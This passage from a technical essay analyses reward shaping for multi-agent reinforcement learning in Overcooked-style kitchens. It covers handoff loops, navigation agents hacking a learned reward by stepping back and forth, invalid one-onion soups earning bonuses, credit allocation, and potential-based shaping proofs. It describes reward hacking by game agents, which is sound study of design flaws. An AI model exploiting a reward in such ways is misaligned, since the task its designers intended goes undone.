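| 35% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 130 | 100 |
| 100% | 230 | 100 |

A team that leaves the loop when its cooking succeeds 10% of the time halves its training return. The return stays lower than it was in the loop until the team improves enough to succeed 35% of the time. Even if the team spends only a tenth of its time on cooking at the 10% success rate, its return falls from 100 to 95.

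This makes the loop a local optimum. The average result of an attempt pushes the team back towards passing below 35% and towards cooking above it. The outcome depends on whether the team is above or below 35% when its behaviour settles.

A team can still escape despite the dip. The algorithm also learns which steps within an attempt went well, so the team can get better at cooking even while it tries less often. A run succeeds if the team becomes skilled enough before its attempts become too rare, and this can vary between seeds.

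### Agents that stepped back and forth

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, found a similar trap in a team navigation task. They trained 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20-by-20 grid full of obstacles, where each agent had to reach one goal after another without colliding with the others. A route planner marked waypoints on the way to each goal, and the original reward included 0.01 for every step onto a waypoint.

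Abboud and Gal made the reward sparse by giving it only every 20 steps. They then trained a neural network to replace it with a reward at every step. Its training used pairs of short stretches of play and required it to give the higher total to whichever stretch had earned more of the original reward.

When the agents explored little, they collected plenty of waypoint reward but reached almost no goals. They had learned to hack the reward by stepping back and forth, which earned them reward on about half their steps. The bicycle agent earned reward in the same way by riding in circles.

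Abboud and Gal then raised the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35. With 32 agents trained by MAPPO, the number of goals reached in a 256-step episode rose from about 1.3 to about 30, nearly one per agent. But the remedy was not reliable, since with eight agents the number rose only from about 0.8 to 1.3.

Abboud and Gal attribute the trap to a feedback loop. Agents that block each other early in training produce repetitive experience, the reward network learns only from that experience, and the agents then adapt to the network. The results support the part about exploration, but they are weaker evidence that adaptation between agents caused the trap, because the experiment had no single-agent version for comparison. Abboud and Gal also counted goals for only one trained policy in each setting, the run with the median reward, so the results do not show how often training fails.

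Reward varied little between runs. In the low-exploration experiments with 16 agents, ten runs with the learned reward averaged 2,156 points of the original reward, with a standard deviation of 28. Without the learned reward, the average was 1,213 and the standard deviation was 79. Runs with different seeds can therefore all earn a similarly high reward while making very little progress on the task.

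### Why one agent cannot leave alone

A single agent can also get stuck in a local optimum, but teams face an additional difficulty. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows this with a small example called the climbing game. Two agents repeatedly choose one of three actions each, at the same time, and both receive the reward given in the table.

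| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A chooses 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A chooses 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, which the agents get when both choose action 1. But learners start by choosing at random, and with a random partner, action 1 earns each agent an average of −6.3. Action 3 earns an average of 3.7 for A and 1.7 for B, more than either of their other actions. So both come to choose action 3, which gives them 5.

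B then discovers that action 2 yields 6 as long as A doesn't change its action. Once B has switched, A discovers that action 2 yields 7. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the learners went through these steps and stayed at 7.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. If A tries action 1 while B stays with action 2, both receive −30, and the same happens if B tries it while A stays. The agents would have to switch together to get 11.

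They rarely learn this through random exploration. Suppose each agent tries action 1 in 5% of rounds and otherwise chooses action 2. Both try action 1 in only one round in 400, and an agent that tries it earns about −28 on average. Action 1 becomes the better choice for either agent only when the other chooses it more than 47% of the time.

Learning algorithms usually explore less as training goes on. Claus and Boutilier needed this decline to prove that their learners settle at some equilibrium, but it also makes the learners less and less likely to leave a poor one. Agents that learned a separate value for every pair of actions did little better. Each could learn that a reward of 11 was available, but still chose the best response to what its partner had been doing.

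The shared value estimate in MAPPO doesn't solve this either, because each agent still adjusts its actions according to how they turn out on average with its partner's current behaviour. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this using the same game.

Claus and Boutilier suggested more optimistic exploration, in which an agent values an action partly by assuming its partner will make the best reply. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a related idea to MAPPO. In a repeated version of the climbing game, the optimistic learner collected 275 points, which matches 11 points in each of 25 rounds. The other three methods collected 175, 175 and 150.

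Two cooks who keep passing an onion back and forth for bonuses can be in a similar position. If the cook by the pot keeps the onion and starts a soup, the handoffs stop. The supplier has learned to wait for the onion to come back and doesn't bring another, so both lose their bonuses and no soup gets made. The supplier also gains nothing by fetching fresh onions if the other cook hands each one back.

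Failed coordination is probably less of a problem in the kitchen than in the climbing game, though. A failed attempt loses the cooks a few bonuses rather than 30 points, and they can see each other. If the supplier fetches another onion whenever the first one fails to return, the other cook can leave the loop unilaterally. Whether the loop is a Nash equilibrium therefore depends on what each cook has learned to do when the routine is interrupted.

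### How much the starting point matters

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* shows that the policies players start with can determine how training ends. One of its experiments uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. The experiment covered 441 starting policies, spanning the full range of probabilities with which each player might cooperate. With ordinary policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and MAPPO, 27% of these starts led to cooperation and the rest led to the poorer equilibrium.

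The experimenters also trained teams in Forced Coordination, with 25 seeds for each method. Even after they restored the standard bonuses, only four of the 25 ordinary PPO teams counted as successful, with scores between 3 and 34.5. The median score was zero for all five methods. None of these teams had a handoff bonus, so a few runs can succeed while most fail even without that bonus. But training lasted only a million steps, and some of the failed teams might have learned later.

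These results also show that a single team can distort an average. One variant averaged 4.77 points across 25 teams because one team scored 117, while the other 24 averaged less than 0.1. Ordinary PPO averaged 3.10 but produced more teams that learned anything.

### Two kinds of handoff team?

Sheng and Paleja's handoff teams may have divided in a similar way, and it is easy to work out what a clean division would look like. If a share $q$ of the teams all score $h$ and the rest score zero, then

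$$\text{mean} = qh, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = h\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Solving these for the share of successful teams gives

$$q = \frac{\text{mean}^2}{\text{mean}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2}.$$

If each team on a layout scored either zero or the same positive score, Pipeline's mean of 48.0 and standard deviation of 47.7 would put about half the teams at zero and the rest near 96. Asymmetric Advantages had a mean of 107.7 and a standard deviation of 80.5, which would put about 36% of the teams (four or five of the 12) at zero and the rest near 168. MAPPO teams without the handoff bonus averaged 105.1 on Pipeline and 176.7 on Asymmetric Advantages. On this reading, the bonus reduced some teams' scores to zero and only slightly lowered the others'.

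This is only an illustration. In Pipeline, twelve scores rising gradually from 0 to about 140 would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation, and would suggest that the bonus slowed the teams down by varying amounts. If the published scores include the handoff bonus, looping teams would not have scored zero. Only the individual scores could show which pattern occurred.

A large spread in scores is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. In Pipeline, influence shaping had a standard deviation of 48.4, slightly more than the handoff bonus, but its mean was much higher, at 155.5. Its spread came largely from unusual success, since the best team scored 272 and alone accounts for about half of the variance. The mean, standard deviation and best score also imply that no influence-shaped team scored below about 35. Plain MAPPO, which has no handoff bonus, had an even larger standard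 deviation, 65.9, in the two-cook version of Pipeline.

The low average is therefore better evidence against the handoff bonus than the spread is. Explaining the spread requires different data that show what the individual teams were doing.

### What experimenters should publish

The most useful addition would be the score of every seed. For 12 teams, the scores fit on one line and show whether the teams fall into two groups. If there are too many runs to list, the quartiles and the best and worst scores are a reasonable substitute. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of games that mix cooperation and competition, Pant and Yu (2026) also use Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of values has more than one peak, before they make claims about mechanisms.

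The scores should count only the intended task. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a study of automatically written rewards, does this by using each team's average task return over 64 episodes as its final score in the kitchen. But Urgun chose between candidate rewards using a single training seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", and luck may have influenced which reward won here.

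Event counts, such as handoffs per delivered soup, are worth reporting alongside task scores. They can be informative even for events that sound like success. When Urgun and Gungor checked one set of teams trained with the standard bonuses, they found that all 407 soups the teams had delivered were invalid.

An interval shows how far chance might have moved an average. For the handoff teams in Pipeline, the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 78 points, compared with about 94 to 116 for MAPPO alone. If the teams fall into two groups, though, the average of 48 describes none of them, and the success rate is more useful. That rate is also uncertain, since six successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 25% to 75%.

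Small experiments can miss occasional failures. If a quarter of all runs fail, five seeds will show no failures 24% of the time, and 12 seeds about 3%. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how uncertainty shrinks with more seeds. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of its eight tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to score similarly. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because a run occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

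Comparing averages without any interval is worse still. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes comparisons of average scores from five runs on Atari games. A change that only added random noise looked like an improvement about half the time, as expected by chance.

Researchers often handle unusual runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *SACHI* (2026), a study of team learning, uses it alongside the ordinary mean because neither lucky runs nor "catastrophic seeds" can distort it. That is often sensible for comparing algorithms, but here the experimenter may need to see the catastrophic seeds. If three of 12 teams ended up passing an onion back and forth, the interquartile mean would leave out all three.

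## How did a standard set of cooking bonuses go wrong?

Urgun and Gungor trained MAPPO teams with the standard bonuses of 3, 3 and 5 points for onions, dishes and cooked soups. The teams played Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the supplier from the cook who has the pots. As usual, each bonus went to the agent that performed the event. In 150 test episodes, the teams delivered 407 soups, none of which matched an order. The order called for three onions, and 386 of the soups held only one. These bonuses are supposed to be safer than the handoff bonus, which Sheng and Paleja chose as an example of a reward that agents might hack.

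### A bonus for soup that nobody ordered

The bonuses date from an older version of the game, in which only a full pot starts cooking, so every cooked soup in a kitchen with only onions was correct. The newer version lets a cook start the pot after adding a single onion. According to the game instructions in *ToM2Vec*, starting the pot locks the recipe, and the ingredients must match an active order exactly. A cook still earns 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, including one that nobody can deliver for points.

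Emptying a pot takes most of the work of a real delivery, which normally keeps agents from farming the onion bonus. That protection fails when the soup is worthless. A one-onion soup earns the team 11 points in bonuses (3 for the onion, 3 for the dish and 5 for the pickup). Serving this invalid soup earns nothing, but it returns the kitchen to its starting state, with an empty pot and two empty-handed cooks, so the team can make another. This breaks Parr's rule in the same way as passing an onion back and forth, although it takes much more work.

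The cook by the pot decides when to start it, so that cook's own earnings matter most. They do not include the 3 points for a dish, which go to the supplier because the dishes are on that side of the counter, as *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) confirms. Urgun and Gungor also split the 20 points for a delivery, giving each cook 10. The cook's earnings are then

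$$\text{one-onion soup: } 3 + 5 = 8, \qquad \text{valid soup: } 9 + 5 + 10 = 24.$$

That is 8 points per onion either way. But the cook gets the 24 points only if all three onions arrive. The next table shows this, assuming the supplier also brings a dish for every soup.

| Onions that reach the pot | Cook starts the pot after each onion | Cook waits for three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
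| 3 | 24 | 24 |

Waiting never earns more than starting the pot at once, and it earns less if the supplier delivers fewer than three onions. Early in training, when onions arrive rarely and by accident, a cook who starts at once will do better than one who waits. Discounting adds to the advantage because the 5 points come sooner.

Three one-onion soups take the cook 18 interactions, while one valid soup takes ten, so a skilled team with plenty of onions on the counter would earn more reward per interaction from the valid recipe. The one-onion habit is therefore probably another local optimum, which suits a team whose supplier brings very few onions.

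The tie at 8 points depends on how the designer divides the delivery reward. The game's standard training code gives each cook the full 20 points, which would make a valid soup worth 34 points to the cook, or about 11 per onion. Waiting would then be better if the cook could count on three onions, but still worse otherwise.

The supplier would do better with valid soups, but it cannot stop the other cook from starting the pot. A one-onion soup earns the supplier 3 points for the dish, and a valid soup earns it 13.

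In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues close this loophole by awarding the bonuses only for actions that fit the current recipe. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) accordingly lists the 5 points as a reward for picking up a correct dish. Experimenters can also switch on a 20-point penalty for delivering the wrong soup, which Gessler and colleagues used to stop a cook from ignoring a teammate's signals and alternating between two possible recipes. The penalty alone would not have solved Urgun and Gungor's problem, because a cook could still pick up an invalid soup for 5 points and leave it on a counter.

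### Comparing an action with standing still

Urgun and Gungor had a language model correct the reward instead of doing it by hand. The model could write reward programs, train teams with them and revise the programs after seeing the results. Urgun and Gungor also gave it a set of measurements that they call an incentive module.

The most useful of these checks compares two rewards in a recorded state where a cook could make a mistake. For example, a cook holding a dish might be standing in front of a finished one-onion soup, when picking it up would be undesirable. The designer subtracts the reward for staying in place from the reward for picking up the soup. If the difference is positive, the reward encourages the mistake at that moment. A designer can do this before training any team, because it only requires running the reward program on stored states.

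With the standard bonuses, the gap for picking up an invalid soup was +5.00. The gap for starting an incomplete recipe was 0.00, so ruining the pot earned the same reward as doing nothing.

That zero reflects a weakness of the method, which looks only one step ahead. Starting the pot early earns nothing immediately, but it leads to the 5 points for the pickup. A designer who checked only the start of cooking would have missed the problem. The designer also has to know which mistakes to check for. Urgun and Gungor designed separate measurements for each task, and it helped that they could define an invalid soup exactly.

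### Removing the bad incentive was not enough

The language model worked in two rounds, with two candidate rewards in each. The table gives the gaps for both mistakes, the average task return per episode and the number of invalid soups delivered per episode. Each row describes one training run, and all runs used the same seed.

| Reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Task return | Invalid soups |
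|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalties for both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: shared credit for onions added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: supplier also credited for a valid soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

After the first repair, the team stopped delivering invalid soups, as intended, but it delivered no valid ones either. The team earned nothing, even though this reward discouraged both mistakes more strongly than any other in the table and was therefore the best by the one-step measure.

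The 407 invalid soups help to explain this. All but 21 contained one onion. If those 21 contained two, the teams used 428 onions in 150 episodes. That is enough for 142 valid soups, or slightly less than one soup and about 19 points per episode. Even a cook who always waited for the third onion would have had very little to serve, because the supplier was also bringing far too few.

The second candidate addressed this by giving both cooks credit when one of them put an onion in a pot where it was useful. In their version of the kitchen, Yu and colleagues similarly count a placement as valid if adding other ingredients can still produce a soup that somebody ordered. The candidate also included a small penalty for holding a dish too early. The return rose to 110.7, or more than five soups per episode. Because the language model made several changes at once, we cannot tell from this run how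 much of the improvement came from sharing credit.

The team reached that score even though the reward still favoured picking up an invalid soup by 0.01. Changing this gap to −0.01 raised the return from 110.7 to 111.3, which amounts to one extra soup over 30 test episodes. The sign of the gap evidently mattered much less than its size, at least after the other changes had given the team a better way to earn reward.

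The final candidate also rewarded the supplier when somebody collected a valid soup. Its task return rose to 128.7, the highest of the candidates, so Urgun and Gungor selected it. In this version, an onion placed by the cook earns the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Starting a valid soup earns 4 points, and picking one up still earns 5. If the cook receives both the starting and pickup rewards, a valid soup is worth about 32 points to the cook and a one-onion soup about 4, so the two are no longer worth the same per onion.

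### The gain on new seeds

A score of 128.7 from one seed is a poor guide to what the reward usually achieves, especially because the language model chose the best of several candidates. Urgun and Gungor therefore froze the selected reward and trained new teams on five seeds that the search had not used. In Forced Coordination, these teams averaged 87.2, roughly two fewer soups per episode than in the development run.

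They compared it with several other rewards. One, the manual reward, consists of the standard bonuses shared equally between the cooks. Another came from a second search, in which the same language model had the same tools but no incentive measurements. A third search was modeled on Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model proposes several rewards at a time and improves on the best.

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
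|---|---|---|
| Manual reward | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 |
| Search without the measurements | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 |
| Search with the measurements | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 |

In Forced Coordination, the selected reward beat the manual one by 21.6 points, or about one soup per episode. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so the results from these five seeds are compatible with no gain. Urgun and Gungor also trained teams with the same selected reward on five other seeds, and the average was about 68. Changing the seeds moved the average by 19 points, almost as much as the apparent gain over the manual reward.

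The teams' behaviour makes a real improvement more plausible. Teams with the manual reward still delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, compared with 0.17 for teams with the selected reward. The gain in valid deliveries was the same size as this difference, about one soup per episode.

The selected reward also led to faster learning, with an average score of 88.5 over the whole of training, against 73.3 for the manual reward. Part of its final lead could therefore come from the short training time. When Urgun and Gungor doubled the training to 819,200 steps, the selected reward averaged 168.0 and the Eureka-style reward 163.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The search without measurements averaged only 101.9, because two of its five runs still produced almost nothing.

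The stronger evidence that invalid soups matter comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone and the onion shortage does not arise. There the selected reward beat the manual one by 185.6 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. But the measurements added little, since the search without them did nearly as well. Its language model also added terms for valid and invalid cooking starts, so it found the same problem without seeing the gaps. In the foraging game, the search with measurements again had the highest average.

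Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, with one language model. Another search could have produced a better or worse reward, and training the chosen reward on more seeds would not measure that variation.

### The same points, paid to one cook

The study's clearest result is about credit allocation. The game's built-in scheme gives the team the same total bonus for any event as the manual reward does, but it gives the whole bonus to the cook who acts instead of sharing it between the cooks. In Forced Coordination, teams averaged 65.6 points when the bonus was shared and 0.4 points, or three valid soups in 150 episodes, when only the acting cook received it. The score fell in all five seeds, and the 95% interval for the drop is 40.9 to 91.6 points.

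Sharing the bonuses also changes the cook's incentives. Each agent gets half of all points, so a one-onion soup is worth 5.5 points to the cook and a valid soup 18.5, or about 6.2 per onion. The cook now slightly prefers the valid recipe, whereas before the two were tied. This comparison alone therefore cannot separate the effect on the supplier from the effect on the cook.

A second test comes closer to doing so. It starts from the selected reward, which already discourages invalid soups, and changes only the credit for placing an ingredient. Let $\ell_i$ be the placement signal for cook $i$. The selected reward pays that cook

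$$\rho_i = \alpha\,\ell_i + \beta \sum_j \ell_j,$$

where the first term is the cook's own credit and the second is shared. The control pays

$$\tilde\rho_i = (\alpha + 2\beta)\,\ell_i,$$

which gives all of the credit to whoever placed the ingredient. With two cooks, both formulas add up to $(\alpha + 2\beta)\sum_j \ell_j$ for the team. Urgun and Gungor used $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1.5$, so the cook's share of a placement rose from 4.5 to 6 points and the supplier's fell from 1.5 to nothing. They fixed the rule for the control before they saw any final result. They also recalculated the rewards for all 120,000 steps of the final test episodes and confirmed that the team total was the same under both formulas.

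The average return fell from about 68 to 0.4, again in every seed. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Without shared credit, the cook received a third more points for each placement, but its total from them fell from about 62 points per episode to about 13.

Urgun and Gungor explain that the supplier stops supplying onions once it receives no share of the credit. This correctly describes what the supplier learns, but the supplier could still gain by supplying them. It receives 10 points for every valid delivery, plus a reward when somebody collects a valid soup. If the other cook reliably made soup, the supplier would earn more by bringing onions than by standing still.

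But these rewards arrive late and, at first, almost never. Suppose that early in training half of the onions set on the counter end up in a pot, but only one in a thousand leads to a delivery. With shared credit, setting down an onion earns the supplier an average of 0.75 points for placements, usually within a few steps. Without shared credit, the same action earns an average of 0.01 points from deliveries, much later. The learning algorithm can hardly detect such a small signal among everything else that happens in an episode. So the supplier does not learn to bring onions, the cook gets no practice at making soup, and the team keeps missing the delivery reward.

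The collapse is therefore a failure of learning rather than a sign that the best policy has changed, and longer training might overcome it. The control teams trained for 409,600 steps. Gessler and colleagues trained for 10 million, about 24 times as many, and their ten self-play teams averaged 199 in Forced Coordination with a standard deviation of 1. Their agents also shared one neural network, so they did not have to learn the supplier's and cook's roles separately. The result shows that a team can master the layout, but it is weak evidence about which change made the difference.

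*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* reports an experiment closer to the control. The cooks split the delivery reward equally, and each got half the usual points for their own events. Most teams still scored zero after a million steps. This fits the explanation, but the experiment included no teams with shared bonuses for comparison, so it is not a second test of credit allocation.

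### Learners that receive one team reward

The credit effect depends on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor's algorithm kept a separate reward for each cook, so moving 1.5 points from the supplier to the cook changed what each of them learned. Many algorithms for teams instead add up all the rewards and train every agent on the total. With those algorithms, splitting a placement's 6 points into 4.5 and 1.5 has the same effect as giving all 6 to one agent, so the drop from 68 to 0.4 could not occur.

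Experimenters who report the same bonuses may therefore be training their agents on quite different rewards. They need to state who receives the 3, 3 and 5 points before anyone can compare their results with another team's.

However, pooling the rewards would not remove the bonus for invalid soup. Under the standard set, a one-onion soup earns the team 11 points, while a valid soup earns 37, or about 12.3 per onion. These per-onion rewards are still close enough for a team short of onions to prefer the easier one-onion soup. The manual reward gives each cook exactly half of the pooled total, and teams trained with it still delivered more than one invalid soup per episode.

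An equal split also rewards a cook who did nothing. This hardly matters with two cooks separated by a counter, because neither can make a soup without the other. But Urgun and Gungor did not test larger teams, where an idle agent could collect a share of the reward for everyone else's work. Difference rewards address this by giving each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action, such as standing still. A supplier whose onion becomes soup would receive credit, while an idle cook would receive none. The calculation has to cover enough time to include the soup, because the team has not yet received any reward when the supplier sets the onion down.

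## What does potential-based shaping guarantee in a team?

Potential-based shaping gives agents no net bonus for cycles such as passing an onion back and forth or serving one-onion soups, because returning to the earlier state takes away the bonus they gained by leaving it. For a single agent, the best policies therefore stay the best. The guarantee is weaker for a team, because agents can settle into poor joint behaviour that none of them can improve by changing only their own policy, and shaping leaves that behaviour as stable as it was.

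### Why the extra rewards cancel

A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agents arrive and a minus sign when they leave, and the two terms are the same size. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After $T$ steps,

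$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and the middle term disappears. In a task with episodes, the designer removes the term by setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode. In both cases, the shaped return is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The agents' policies do not affect the starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and does not change the ranking of policies.

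Ng and colleagues stated this result for optimal policies. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. For example, a policy 5 points short of the best before shaping is still 5 points short after it.

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to carry a weight uphill depends on the starting and final heights, not on the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out this analogy in full, and the analogy gives designers a test. Under potential-based shaping, two routes with the same first state, the same last state and the same number of steps must earn the same total extra reward. The handoff bonus fails this test because passing an onion across the counter and back earns $2b$, while standing still for just as long earns nothing.

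### Turning the handoff bonus into a potential

A designer can use a potential to reward getting onions across the counter. Let $\Phi$ be $b$ times the number of onions that the cook by the pot is holding or has used in a soup still in the kitchen.

Take $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and suppose that the cook picks up the first onion and puts it back on the counter four steps later. The pickup earns 0.99. On each of the next three steps the potential stays at 1, which costs 0.01 a step. Putting the onion back costs 1. After discounting,

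$$0.99 - 0.01\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3) - 0.99^4 = 0.$$

The cook still earns a reward for taking the onion, which is the purpose of shaping. Single steps around a loop can earn large shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but the shaping rewards over the full loop add up to zero.

In the earlier kitchen example, a skilled team delivers ten soups in an episode and a looping pair makes 100 handoffs. Their undiscounted training returns are as follows.

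| $b$ | Cooking, event bonus | Loop, event bonus | Cooking, potential | Loop, potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 290 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | 350 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

With potential-based shaping, the threshold of 2.86 disappears, and no value of $b$ makes the loop better than cooking. One-onion soups also become less attractive, because the shaping rewards cancel out over each full cycle for any potential.

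The last two columns are also the task returns, because shaping added nothing to the total and only moved reward to earlier steps. The cook earns 1 point for picking up each of the three onions in a soup. The delivery then earns 17 points instead of 20, because the three onions have left the kitchen and the potential falls by 3.

Shaping can go wrong if the potential is too large. With $b = 10$, the three onions earn 30 points and the delivery gives a net reward of $20 - 30 = -10$. Delivering is still the better choice, because a team that keeps the soup loses the 30 points at the end of the episode anyway. But a team that has not yet learned about that loss will experience delivery as a penalty. A better potential would keep rising as the soup gets closer to the serving area and stay below the 20 points that the delivery is worth.

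### What the proof needs

The proof relies on a few conditions, and software can easily violate them.

The discount factor in the shaping formula must be the one the learner uses. Suppose a designer leaves it out and gives a shaping reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to agents that discount at 0.99. Taking the onion now earns 1 point, and putting it back four steps later loses 1 point, which is discounted to about 0.96. Each round trip gains about 0.04, so the agents again have an incentive to repeat the loop, although a much smaller one than before.

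In a task without an end, the potential must also be bounded so that $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Any potential that counts onions in a kitchen is bounded, because the kitchen can hold only a limited number.

Shaping can also make an agent prefer the wrong final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. An agent receives $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the first and $1000\gamma$ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ is above $10/99$, or about 0.1. Practically every discount factor in use is higher than that. The problem arises because shaping subtracts a state's potential only when the agent leaves that state, and the agent never leaves a final state.

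Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last step. That does not work, because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end. The potential has to be zero wherever the episode stops, including when time runs out, as it does in Overcooked. The same arrangement of onions in the kitchen therefore has zero potential when it ends an episode and its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of one.

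Suppose the potential is the number of handoffs so far, which requires adding a counter to the state. Without discounting, each handoff raises the potential by 1 and earns 1 point, just like the event bonus, so a hundred handoffs earn 100 points. If the potential drops to zero at the end, as the rule requires, the last step subtracts 100 points and the handoffs earn nothing overall. If the designer forgets this rule, the agents keep all 100 points, and the shaping reward is the same as the old handoff bonus. Even with the rule in place, this potential would be very bad for learning, because the penalty comes hundreds of steps after the handoffs that caused it.

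The guarantee still holds if designers change the potential during training, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in a later paper. Bahrpeyma restates the condition that each step must subtract the potential in effect when the agents leave a state and add the one in effect when they arrive in the next.

### Does every other reward fail?

People often overstate the second half of the theorem. Ng and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is also necessary, but only in the sense that any other added reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a single agent's task.

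A handoff bonus of 1 is not potential-based, yet it leaves cooking as the best behaviour in the example kitchen. The theorem implies only that the same bonus would fail in some other environment. If a soup took 80 steps instead of 40 and the cooks needed two steps per handoff instead of four, the threshold would be $20/37$, or about 0.54, and a bonus of 1 would make the loop the better choice. A designer who knows the kitchen well can calculate the threshold and use an event bonus safely, at least as far as the optimum is concerned, but a designer who doesn't know it needs a potential.

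The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, so any state might follow any other. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, which trace the first half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975, call the second half a partial converse for this reason. Real designers know more about the environment, for example that a cook cannot jump across the kitchen.

Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is often still the only added reward that is always safe, even when the designer can rule out some moves but is unsure about the rest, as with a grid whose walls could be anywhere. This holds if, wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them.

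### The ideal potential

A potential can be any function of the state, so the theorem does not help a designer to pick a good one. There is, however, an ideal. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that the best policy earns from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. If the designer sets $\Phi = V^*$, the expected shaped reward for action $a$ is

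$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is called the advantage of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other action, and its magnitude is the return lost by taking that action instead of the best one.

Suppose the supplier is holding the third onion for a soup. If the supplier sets it down next to the other cook, the soup arrives 30 steps later. Ignore all later soups and take $\gamma = 0.99$.

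| What the supplier does | Expected shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Sets the onion down next to the cook | 0 |
| Waits one step first | −0.15 |
| Sets it down where fetching it delays the soup by ten steps | −1.40 |

An event bonus would give the same reward for both placements. Shaping with the ideal potential rewards them differently right away, because the value of the next state already includes the cook's walk, the cooking time and the delivery. An agent trained on this reward could choose the action with the highest reward on the next step, without looking further ahead.

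Anyone who knows $V^*$ has already solved the task, so designers have to approximate it. Klassen describes two of the potentials that Ng and colleagues tried. In a grid where 80% of moves succeed and the rest go in a random direction, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the reward still to come when every step loses a point. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags already collected. The second method would suit a cook's task well, with progress counted through the seventeen interactions of a delivery.

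$V^*$ also causes a problem in a team, because it is the value of a state if everybody plays perfectly from then on. Early in training, the cook by the pot is still learning and will probably leave the onion on the counter, so a placement that earns the top shaped reward may achieve nothing. This does no lasting damage, but "all downstream effects" here means the effects with an ideal partner.

### Shaping as a first guess

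*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) offers another way to understand potential-based shaping. The paper considers Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

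Compare two such learners. One starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and the second in proportion to

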